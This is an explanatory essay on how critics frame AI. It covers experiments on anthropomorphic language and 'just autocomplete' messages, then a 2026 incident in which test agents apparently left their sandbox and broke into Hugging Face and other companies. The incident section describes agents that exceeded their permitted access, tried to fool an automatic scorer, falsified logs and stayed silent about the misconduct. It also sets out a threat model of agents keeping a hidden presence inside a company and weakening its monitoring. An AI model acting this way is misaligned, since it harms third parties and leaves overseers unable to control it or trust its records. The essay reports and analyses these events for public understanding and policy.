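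These readers also seemed to describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms when using their own words. The evidence is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, but frightening articles may encourage people to talk about AI as if it were human, in addition to any effect in the other direction.

Humanlike descriptions may have more effect on whom people blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other its recommendation "was generated". They concluded that presenting the chatbot as an agent made people hold the company less responsible, and made students with little experience of AI hold the chatbot more responsible.

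The average scores differ slightly in the opposite direction from the one Petersen and Almor reported. On a scale up to 100, students who read the first version gave the company 72 points of responsibility, and those who read the second gave it 69. The reported result appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for each student's experience with AI. The two versions differ in content as well as grammar, because only the first calls the advice an error.

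Two other experiments used stronger descriptions of AI and found clearer effects on blame or credit. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI system more responsibility for a work of art when the researchers described it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. In *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, some participants read about an AI named Tony, "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", and then divided responsibility for a harm among five parties. The researchers concluded that people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. But they had also told these participants that Tony had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions. People who believed that had a reason to blame Tony, so the experiment tested the effect of claims about what an AI can do as well as wording.

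People who call an AI a tool may still blame it. Participants in *Intelligence brings responsibility* gave an AI assistant a share of the responsibility, even though most of them described it as a tool when questioned afterwards. Perhaps people use "responsible" loosely, to mean that something was part of the cause. If so, someone could deny that an agent has a mind and still say it was responsible for deleting files.

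Bender helped to test a related worry, that humanlike language makes people trust software too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, one described in humanlike terms and the other in plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the humanlike product, though there were exceptions. In the first of the two studies, 64% of the people who chose a trading program had seen it described as if it could think, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the wording made no difference. Participants often gave reasons unrelated to the wording, such as how much was at stake if the product failed. The result suggests that changing the verbs in product descriptions won't do much by itself to change how far people trust the products. It doesn't refute Bender's advice to avoid humanlike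 language, which also rests on accuracy and accountability.

### Teaching people that chatbots predict words

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) comes closest to testing the autocomplete message. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 Americans who knew little about AI and assigned them to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The "machine" video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The "tool" video gave advice on using them, and the "companion" video described them as social beings with empathy. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

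People who watched the machine video attributed about as much mental life to language models as people who watched no video. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups, and the effect appeared again when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025. It seems easier to strengthen people's belief that language models have minds than to weaken it, though most participants already rated emotions and bodily feelings so low that those ratings had little room to fall.

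The machine video did change how people felt about language models. On average, those who had watched it rated their feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who hadn't watched a video. They were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Most Americans in the Searchlight survey didn't know how chatbots produce their answers, and these results suggest that finding out might reassure them. Someone who is confident that an agent will do what they want could easily give it access to their email or bank account.

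But the machine video made people more careful in one respect. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta. The videos made no overall difference to how often people agreed with Theta, but when its explanation contradicted its answer, people who had watched the machine video went along with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Knowing how the software works may help people notice a mistake on the screen, but it is little help when an agent makes the mistake out of sight.

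The machine video was also much friendlier to language models than the skeptics are. It never called the models useless, overhyped or incapable of harm, and it ended by telling viewers that the models are transforming society. Chen and colleagues didn't mention agents, and they didn't measure fear, blame or support for regulation.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of shorter explanations. In a pilot survey of 250 people, the institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested five definitions that described AI as a way of finding patterns in data. One added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". This definition and a simpler one worked best at getting people to think of AI as detecting patterns instead of as something sentient. In later surveys of 7,867 adults, the researchers measured support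 for policies to prevent AI from causing harm, but they tested messages about bias and compared each one with no message.

The pilot also shows how easily researchers can build the parrot argument into their measurements. FrameWorks Institute grouped the beliefs that AI is sentient and autonomous under a single theme. Its test of understanding counted the statement "AI is completely autonomous and doesn't need humans to function" as a misconception. The statement is false as written, but someone who worries that an agent may act for hours without supervision might partly agree with it, and would then appear to understand AI less well than someone who had never considered the possibility.

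*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) adds to the evidence that reassuring messages can reduce support for regulation. In its experiment with 2,142 Americans, those who read that AI is good for the environment supported regulation less. A message that AI is only autocomplete might reassure people similarly, but it might also make them more eager to regulate companies that sell unreliable software.

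### The missing experiment

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether a "just autocomplete" message lowers concern about AI agents. They could do so by randomly assigning people to read that message, a warning about agents, both, or neither. Articles on an unrelated subject would fill the gaps so that all four groups read the same amount.

The skeptical message should sound like what critics really write about text prediction and hype. The warning should describe in plain language something an agent did, such as deleting a company's records, without suggesting that it had motives. Researchers could then calculate whether skepticism changes the effect of the warning:

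interaction = (both − skeptical message only) − (warning only − neither).

Each term is a group's average level of concern. The invented averages below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show three possible outcomes.

| Effect of the skeptical message | Neither | Skeptical message only | Warning only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers concern, but the warning works as well as before | 50 | 45 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
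| Weakens the warning | 50 | 50 | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Strengthens the warning | 50 | 50 | 60 | 68 | +8 |

Piper feared the result in the second row when she complained that the parrot slogan lets people dismiss warnings. The result in the third row would be expected if most people reasoned like Marcus and worried more about agents because they thought the software was unreliable.

An experiment like this needs many participants. Suppose the warning raises concern by 0.4 standard deviations and the skeptical message halves that effect. About 200 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the warning's effect on its own, but the same chance of detecting that reduction would require about 3,140, or 785 in each group. Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies had 3,000 people each, so recruiting that many people is feasible.

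Researchers should measure concern with several questions rather than just asking whether AI is dangerous. They should ask separately how likely an agent is to make a serious mistake, how likely it is to take harmful actions that nobody ordered, and how likely people are to lose the ability to stop such systems. They should also ask how participants would divide the blame among the user, the employer, the developer and the software, and which specific rules they support. Participants should also set up an actual agent while researchers record which permissions they grant it, since people may express concern and then grant every permission. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether participants remembered the slogan but not the warning.

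Researchers could also ask participants what they took the skeptical message to mean. Some may conclude only that language models don't understand text, while others may conclude that the models can't do much or that warnings about them are marketing. If concern about agents falls only among people who draw the stronger conclusions, critics could keep explaining how the software works and add a sentence saying it can still do harm. Researchers could test that sentence by having an extra group read a skeptical message and a warning from the same author.

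## How critics reacted when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). OpenAI later admitted to further break-ins. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that had examined some of OpenAI's records, published a longer one.

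Some critics took the break-ins for a publicity story, some blamed a negligent company, and some saw a step toward an AI takeover. Many made up their minds in July, when little evidence was public, so later reports are a good test of what they said.

### A publicity story

On 27 July, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) accused OpenAI of "using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion". Wilkins relied on John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who saw a pattern going back to February 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. A $1 billion investment from Microsoft followed. Thickstun summed up the method as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is".

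That history is a fair reason for suspicion. But nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-2 was dangerous, whereas this time another company, Hugging Face, had been broken into. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly confirmed the break-in and called it "mind-blowing" that it had happened autonomously. Wilkins mentioned this, but still thought it was too early to tell whether OpenAI's story was accurate.

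Casey Newton met the same suspicion when he posted about the incident on Bluesky. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he quoted a user who called the news "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton thought this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken several days to notice. He was more sympathetic to the weaker claim that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a real security failure as proof of its models' abilities, though he doubted that the benefit could outweigh the damage. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A few hostile replies also aren't enough to establish how common the marketing theory was.

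Evidence for the weaker version appeared in August, when OpenAI employees discussed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. One of them, Michael Dalton, called it a "watershed moment for computer security". In October, Higgins (2026) cited the talk in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* as part of a wider complaint that journalists, researchers and politicians had been "mindlessly repeating AI company ad copy". His examples include Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, who wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

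Higgins also claimed, more boldly, that the agents had not really been cheating or hacking. He said they were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed them to, and that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own findings. According to Sabin's summary, an OpenAI team had noticed agents going online without permission about two months before the disclosure. Higgins reasoned that either OpenAI had permitted the access to Hugging Face or its guardrails were inadequate. The guardrails clearly were inadequate, but getting past them without permission still counts as breaking in.

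The claim that the story was inflated became harder to defend after outsiders investigated. The METR and Redwood researchers found that more agents had taken part than anyone had reported. OpenAI admitted missing warning signs and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Wilkins wrote before any of this was known, but Higgins wrote afterward. His stronger point was that the METR report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation.

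### The company's negligence

Other skeptics accepted that the break-ins had happened but thought the coverage made the software seem more capable than it was. On 30 July, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agents had also reached accounts on four other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that one such case "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The headline compared the AI to a bear rather than a mastermind, and security researchers described the attack as loud, old-fashioned and stoppable.

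The bear is a good comparison but not a comforting one, because when a zoo negligently leaves a cage open, the animal is still loose.

Later reporting strongly supported the charge of negligence. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, that the staff on call had decided not to stop the test, and that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story.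 The employees said the company added no new security measures.

The newspaper's reporters had seen the messages, and the account fits what OpenAI had already admitted. The company disputes the broader picture. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story on the website DoNews, includes a spokesman's reply that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster.

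A month earlier, Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, had offered an explanation for such neglect: "Follow the money." He argued that companies racing to build better models have a strong incentive to skimp on security. Newton had complained in July that the same phrase often leads people into conspiracy theories, but judging by the e-mails, Catalini seems to have used it well. Executives anxious to release a product have an obvious reason to skip precautions and much less reason to invent an incident that would delay it.

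Negligence explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried to break into other companies' systems. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have contributed. In one training run, models had earned rewards after exploiting their environment in ways nobody intended, which makes such behavior more likely in future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, blamed both poor security and careless training.

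### Patel's "civilizations" and Seth's reply

On the last weekend of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, a retelling of the two long reports "in plain English". In it, three secret societies of agents arise inside OpenAI, one after another. Olson (2026) notes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither report uses the word "civilizations". Patel compared two of the agents to Philip II of Macedon and Alexander the Great, called others "brave comrades", and described the shutdown of agents as death.

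Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied that this was "dangerously misleading". Seth didn't deny the danger, and agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things". The next day Marcus (2026) reprinted most of the reply and endorsed it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth gave three reasons for not describing the agents in human terms. Such language distracts people from the lax testing and poor sandboxing (isolating software from other systems) that let the agents get out. It may also lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and it encourages campaigns for AI rights by suggesting that agents might die or suffer.

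Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg, shared the first worry. "The danger is real, but the failures were human," she wrote. She also objected to calling AI companies "labs", because the word makes commercial firms sound like scientific institutions. Eryk Salvaggio had similarly complained in August that the people who build and deploy such systems hide behind the results and blame "a system from nowhere".

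It is less certain that human language has this effect. Experiments on wording gave mixed results about whom readers hold responsible, and some of the most alarmed commentators also blamed people freely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, joked that as fiction the story would have seemed implausible, with "the humans too blind and stupid". Describing an AI in human terms also doesn't logically rule out blaming people. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke imagines that a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face. In that case, people could blame OpenAI without first proving that the interns were mindless.

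### Do words like "want" help to predict what agents do?

Seth's second reason was that agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". Catalini likewise saw the models as solving the kind of problem that developers had repeatedly trained them on, without evil intent.

Patel replied in an addendum, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, that he saw no value in refusing "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" for behavior that makes no sense without it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with the essay, said in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) that such language is extremely hard to avoid. Gizmodo's reporter mostly sided with the critics but admitted using "groupthink" and "altruism" in an earlier article on the incident.

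Goedecke explained the reasoning behind this reply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps to predict what it will do. For instance, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it is trying to protect its king than by following its arithmetic, whether or not it feels anything. People similarly say that a company such as Amazon wants something, even if no employee wants it.

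Much of the disagreement comes from treating all of Patel's words alike. Some describe a pattern that an investigator could look for in the records, but others imply an experience or a social life that no record could confirm.

| Patel's wording | What the records could show | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents "naturally assumed" something | Messages that state it, and later actions that fit it | Little |
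| Agents became "giddy with excitement" | Messages in capital letters | A feeling |
| Agents "died" | Their runs ended | A life that someone lost |
| Agents formed a "civilization" | Many agents exchanged messages and divided up work | A society with its own history |

Seth rejected all of these, arguing that agents don't assume, think or want anything. His case is strong for the last three rows but weaker for the first, because a word like "assumed" can express a definite claim that turns out to be right or wrong.

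In July most people thought that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Newton corrected his own earlier account in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The agents could already work out the answers. According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the better explanation involves a mistaken belief as well as a different goal. "They did what their code told them" would have fitted both explanations, so it couldn't have helped an investigator decide which was true.

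Training is still relevant. To prevent another incident, an engineer needs both Catalini's explanation of where the agents' tendencies came from and Cotra's explanation of what those tendencies led to on a particular occasion.

Goedecke also claimed that treating agents as broadly human-like, instead of as "stochastic parrots", explains their cooperation, hierarchies, and willingness to sacrifice for the group, as well as the refusals and arguments among them. But people sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so either behavior would have fit his theory.

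The agents were strikingly unlike people in at least one respect. The METR researchers found between three and six examples of an agent briefly considering whether to alert a human to the misconduct, and none of those agents did so. The agents ran on only two models, so their choices were far from independent. If 1,200 employees had known about such a scheme, and each had independently had just a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000, so anyone who thought of the agents as a crowd of individuals would have expected at least one to report it.

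The word "sacrifice" can also mislead. Some agents volunteered to end their runs early to benefit the others. In a person this would be heroic, and therefore rare. But if an agent loses nothing by stopping, it may stop whenever that helps with the shared task, and a safety engineer who assumed it had an instinct for self-preservation would be unprepared. The behavior is still compatible with Hinton's argument about survival, since an agent has no reason to keep running when stopping serves its goal better.

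Seth's third reason, about AI rights, will mainly persuade people who already agree that agents have no experiences. Goedecke thinks nobody knows whether people can build a conscious machine. People can decide how securely to confine an agent without settling that question.

### "More than 50% of the way" to a takeover

Cotra drew a much more frightening conclusion than Patel had. She wrote that, compared with earlier cases, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was impressed by the agents' inclinations rather than their skill. More of them had worked together, on longer and more ambitious plans, and they had falsified records of their actions.

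Newton quotes her argument at length. She argued that after another jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months. Once established, they could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. Those models could then make the group even harder to find and remove.

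Cotra's "50%" was her judgment of how far along a route the agents had come, not a probability, and she gave no unit of distance. The rest of the route may be harder. For instance, it requires long-lasting secrecy, and these agents left tens of thousands of messages behind and mostly failed in their attempts to alter the logs. Cotra worried that later agents would hide their activity better, and that the world might not get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late". People can at least check her forecast about capability, though not before the end of February 2027.

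Patel thought that part of this might already have happened. Agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the METR investigation didn't cover what they did with it. Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up a lasting presence there, although he doubted that they had. Higgins later used the limits of the same investigation to argue that readers should take its conclusions "with a grain of salt". The gap in the evidence supports neither of them, but it is a reason for a fuller investigation.

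Some of the alarm came from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems" in the attack. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

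Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo thought people had no basis for putting numbers on the odds of extinction, and compared the habit to a late-night conversation in a college dormitory. He still took from the warnings that developers were rapidly advancing a technology that often does things they didn't intend. This distinction is sensible because the break-ins are good evidence of unintended actions but provide very little evidence about the odds of extinction.

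### Three articles on 14 September

Futrelle (2026) had expected progressive critics of AI to spread these warnings, but he wrote in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on 14 September, that a "surprisingly large subset" had dismissed them as a perverse kind of marketing. He compared the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. His list included four companies that Anthropic's agents had hacked, one that Meta's had hacked, a German wiki, and RubyGems, a repository that programmers use to share code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems but called their actions "benign".

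Futrelle's argument didn't depend on the agents having human feelings. Like Seth, he held that they "are not living beings and can't actually feel excitement", but he was still afraid. He also pointed out that people could deliberately direct a similar swarm at a government website or a water system, so agents wouldn't have to escape to be dangerous.

Futrelle's case against the marketing theory is strongest where he discusses Coxon, because an employee who denounces a company on his way out is unlikely to be advertising it. He is less convincing about how many progressives were in denial, because he described "a vocal clutch" of skeptics on social media and didn't count them. In the Politico poll, which began the day before his article appeared, most Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

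On the same day, Ed Zitron, a technology writer who regards the AI boom as a financial bubble, published a long attack on Coxon, *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026). He objected that Coxon talked about uncontrollable entities when the subject was "poorly-programmed cloud software" belonging to some of the world's largest companies. He argued that such talk leaves nobody responsible and omits harms he thought mattered more, including ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and mass shootings, and pollution from the gas turbines that power a data center.

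Zitron combined the two criticisms of AI in an unusual way. He thought the software was bad and the people in charge of it dangerous, but he rejected the fear that the software itself would take over. He was surely justified in saying that the Hugging Face incident doesn't prove Coxon right about extinction. But he also said that AI "can't really do the things he's talking about", when agents had already broken into several companies without orders. Poor programming makes such break-ins more alarming. Zitron also ridiculed the idea that an AI could make ten thousand copies of itself, because a model's weights take up terabytes. This is a good objection to copies spreading across ordinary computers, but a weaker one inside a data center that already runs the model, where one set of weights can serve many agents.

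He quoted a sharper criticism by Emily Forlini of Fortune, who complained that Coxon had produced no e-mails or specific cases in which leaders had disregarded warning signs. Two weeks later the New York Times published that kind of evidence. Because it concerned security at OpenAI rather than extinction, it supported the case against the companies more than it supported Coxon's forecast.

The third article, Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), applied the distraction hypothesis to the new warnings. Lennard argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Ball wrote that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story, although Turing and Wiener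 had worried about losing control of machines long before that industry existed.

Not all left-leaning writers sided with either Futrelle or his opponents. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compared his own side's skepticism with climate denial and concluded, "The deniers are us." Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* left the question of extinction open, called other catastrophes a clear risk, and asked why private companies should have such power. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly denied that AI would exterminate humanity, but thought the fear might help a movement against big technology companies. The idea that a false warning could be politically useful is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis.

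### What the critics wanted done

People who disagreed about what the agents were often asked for similar things.

| Who | Main concern | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Lax testing and misleading language | Much better evaluation and sandboxing |
| Marcus | Executives who ignored warnings, and a government that didn't stop them | New management, a liable board and serious regulation |
| Higgins | Observers who repeat companies' claims | More careful reporting, and details of the agents' permissions and restrictions |
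| Futrelle | Agents out of control, and progressives who shrug it off | Aggressive regulation |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Agents that could take over the internet within a year | A slowdown, with outside evaluators inside companies |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Capabilities growing faster than people can understand or control them | Government plans for a coordinated slowdown |

The two criticisms overlap most clearly on regulation. Marcus insisted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that "so-called rogue agents" do what companies program them to do, while Futrelle thought that agents had escaped their makers' control. But both wanted the government to restrain the companies, and both had lost patience with promises of self-regulation. Futrelle criticized Amodei for making most of his proposals voluntary.

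Higgins and Amodei are a less likely pair, since Higgins thought the press had believed the industry's propaganda and Amodei runs one of the largest AI companies. Yet Higgins wanted to know which restrictions had been in force, and an evaluator stationed inside a company would be well placed to find out. Such an evaluator might not be able to publish the answer, however, and the METR investigators had worked within limits on what they examined.

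Proposals for a slowdown were more divisive. In July nearly 1,400 technology employees, among them senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". A skeptic who accepts Catalini's explanation has a reason to agree with them, since companies that feel less hurried might take more care over security. But some investors saw the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would hold back their competitors. One of them, Chamath Palihapitiya, predicted that campaigners would use Patel's essay to "shut down open source", meaning models that anyone can download and run. The investors' suspicion is about motives, like the marketing theory, but it is more reasonable because a person can hold it while accepting every fact about the break-ins.

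Hardly anyone opposed better containment, but people disagreed about whether it would be enough. If careless sandboxing was the whole problem, a careful company could fix it and continue without slowing down. If training also makes agents likely to work around whatever blocks a task, they will test even stronger barriers more severely as they improve. OpenAI's own findings point to both causes. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent study of hacking skills tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no company had a robust solution.

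This disagreement matters less for liability. Constantin described the incident as a legal gray zone, but a negligence claim would depend largely on what OpenAI's executives knew and what precautions they took, whatever the agents may have "wanted". Marcus expected the report of the employees' warnings to be the first exhibit in any lawsuit, and compared it to the Ford Pinto scandal, in which Ford knew about a dangerous fuel tank.

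## Activists, politicians and the dispute on the left in 2026

Columnists can reach the same conclusion about regulation without working together, but activists and politicians have to choose allies to win votes or organize large protests. That choice caused arguments on the American left throughout 2026, many of them about whether language models are anything more than autocomplete.

### "The left is missing out on AI"

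In February, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the AI and politics newsletter Transformer, that the left had persuaded itself that AI was something "to hate, to mock, and to ignore". His evidence was mostly quotations. The writer Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and The Nation had compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. A social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" had more than 70,000 likes. Kagan-Kans traced the idea to Emily Bender and the stochastic parrots paper, which has been cited about 8,000 times. A Jacobin writer had made a similar charge from within the left in *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, complaining that leftists were giving up a chance to shape the technology.

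These hand-picked quotations don't all show complacency. The writer in The New Republic says that chatbots require vast amounts of computing power and labor, and the one in The New York Review of Books calls them plagiarists. Both writers deny that the software thinks, but they also complain about what it does.

Kagan-Kans blamed the universities for part of the problem. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, which has the computing power they need. Those who stayed in academia are more skeptical, and peer review is so slow that their papers often describe models a generation or two old. People who trust professors but not companies therefore hear mainly from skeptics.

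The essay compares the autocomplete argument to climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't. Similarly, "It just predicts the next token" describes a mechanism but leaves open how large its effects are. The comparison is fair to anyone who concludes from the mechanism that AI can't matter. But scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and nobody has a comparable method for estimating how many jobs a better model will eliminate or how likely it is to escape control. Unlike most climate deniers, Bender has also called for years for tighter regulation of the industry she criticizes.

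Kagan-Kans worried most that skepticism leads to inaction, because people who expect the AI bubble to burst have no reason to plan for what comes after. In the fall of 2025, the magazine n+1 predicted that AI progress would stall. Three much stronger models came out within weeks, and a year later the prediction looks even worse.

The essay gives skeptics some credit. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who rejects the autocomplete view, pointed out that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers almost useless. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that newcomers hear executives warn that their products might destroy the world, see them keep building, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

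### Popular, but right about AI?

Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which more Americans were concerned about AI than enthusiastic about it, to successful campaigns against data centers, and to popular proposals to regulate AI in New York, Colorado and California. He credited much of this to left-liberal criticism, including the film and television strikes of 2023, in which actors and screenwriters tried to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs. He also suspected that people who call the left ignorant about AI want to change the terms of the debate.

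Merchant and Kagan-Kans were largely answering different questions, since a movement can win over the public while some of its writers misjudge the technology. Merchant is also a poor example of the view that Kagan-Kans attacked. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and that there was little dispute that it can write code.

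Gita Jackson defended the parrot view more directly in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson argued that doing a simple calculation billions of times "doesn't make the base process somehow more substantial", so language models are still "fancy pattern-matching machines". Each step is indeed simple, but so are the steps of every computer program, including those that land aircraft. Jackson also cited models' failure to count the Rs in "strawberry", but models receive tokens rather than letters, so this test is a poor guide to whether they can reason.

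Jackson's other argument is about who benefits from a new technology, and it applies to AI however well the software works. Jackson points to Silicon Valley's earlier promise that machines would let people work less. Instead, ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft took over an industry and left people working more.

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though she found Merchant persuasive on some points. Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. She wrote that many of her colleagues believe chatbots only make statistical guesses, but that whether they are wrong "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society. In *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle* (2026), Freddie Hayward similarly allowed that the skeptics might be right about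 the technology, but thought the public was already angry and that politicians could use that anger.

Bracy's main complaint was that progressives talked too much about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" and too little about what AI does to people's children, relationships and sense of purpose. The most compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. She thought progressives couldn't tell a moving story about AI if they had already conceded that it wasn't important.

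She is right that a coalition can campaign on wages or electricity bills without deciding what AI is. Rules for agents are harder to write without settling that question. Legislators who expect agents to make clumsy mistakes might require companies to keep backups and pay for damage. If they also expect agents to get around security measures, they would want outsiders to test those measures before each release.

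### Can software that works badly take someone's job?

Kagan-Kans accused critics of contradicting themselves about jobs, saying the left thinks that executives are out to replace workers but also that they are idiots who can't manage it. The essay quotes Doctorow, who wrote that bosses are "mass-firing productive workers and replacing them with janky AI", and Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote in *The AI Con* that AI won't replace your job but will make it much worse.

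Bender and Hanna's sentence contains no contradiction, because it denies that AI will replace the worker at all. Doctorow's claim also makes sense once one remembers that the employer doesn't bear all the costs of bad work. An employer profits from a worse replacement, while people as a whole lose, whenever

employer's loss from worse work < wage − cost of software < employer's loss + everyone else's loss.

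Suppose a customer service worker costs a company $50,000 a year and a chatbot costs $5,000. The chatbot's poorer service loses the company $20,000 in sales and costs customers $40,000 in wasted time and uncorrected mistakes. The company still comes out $25,000 ahead, but everyone together is $15,000 worse off, even if the worker immediately finds an equally good job. In her introduction to a conversation with Merchant, *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, the podcaster Kelly Hayes asked what follows if a mediocre technology can still transform society.

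The charge still partly applies to anyone who predicts that employers will lose money by firing workers en masse, because competitors that kept their staff should eventually win the customers. Critics can reply that hype and pressure from investors may mislead bosses for years, and Doctorow fears that by then companies won't be able to rehire the people they fired. But the worse the software is, the fewer workers it can profitably replace, so a critic who thinks AI is nearly useless should expect limited damage to employment.

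Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, does draw that conclusion. He writes that generative AI can't replace people "on any meaningful scale", and cites figures showing that European productivity grew steadily until 2020 and has fallen since. The figures are weak evidence, because the decline started about two years before ChatGPT's release. His reporting on Germany is more useful. Die Linke, a left-wing party, put its demand to share the benefits of AI near the end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, one of its elected officials, said that algorithmic discrimination and surveillance were easier for the party to explain to voters.

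Companies that deploy agents have an incentive similar to that of the company that hires the chatbot. A company benefits from giving an agent broad access or testing it in a hurry, while part of the harm may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. This can happen whether or not the company or its critics believe that the agent understands anything.

### Sanders and the "runaway train"

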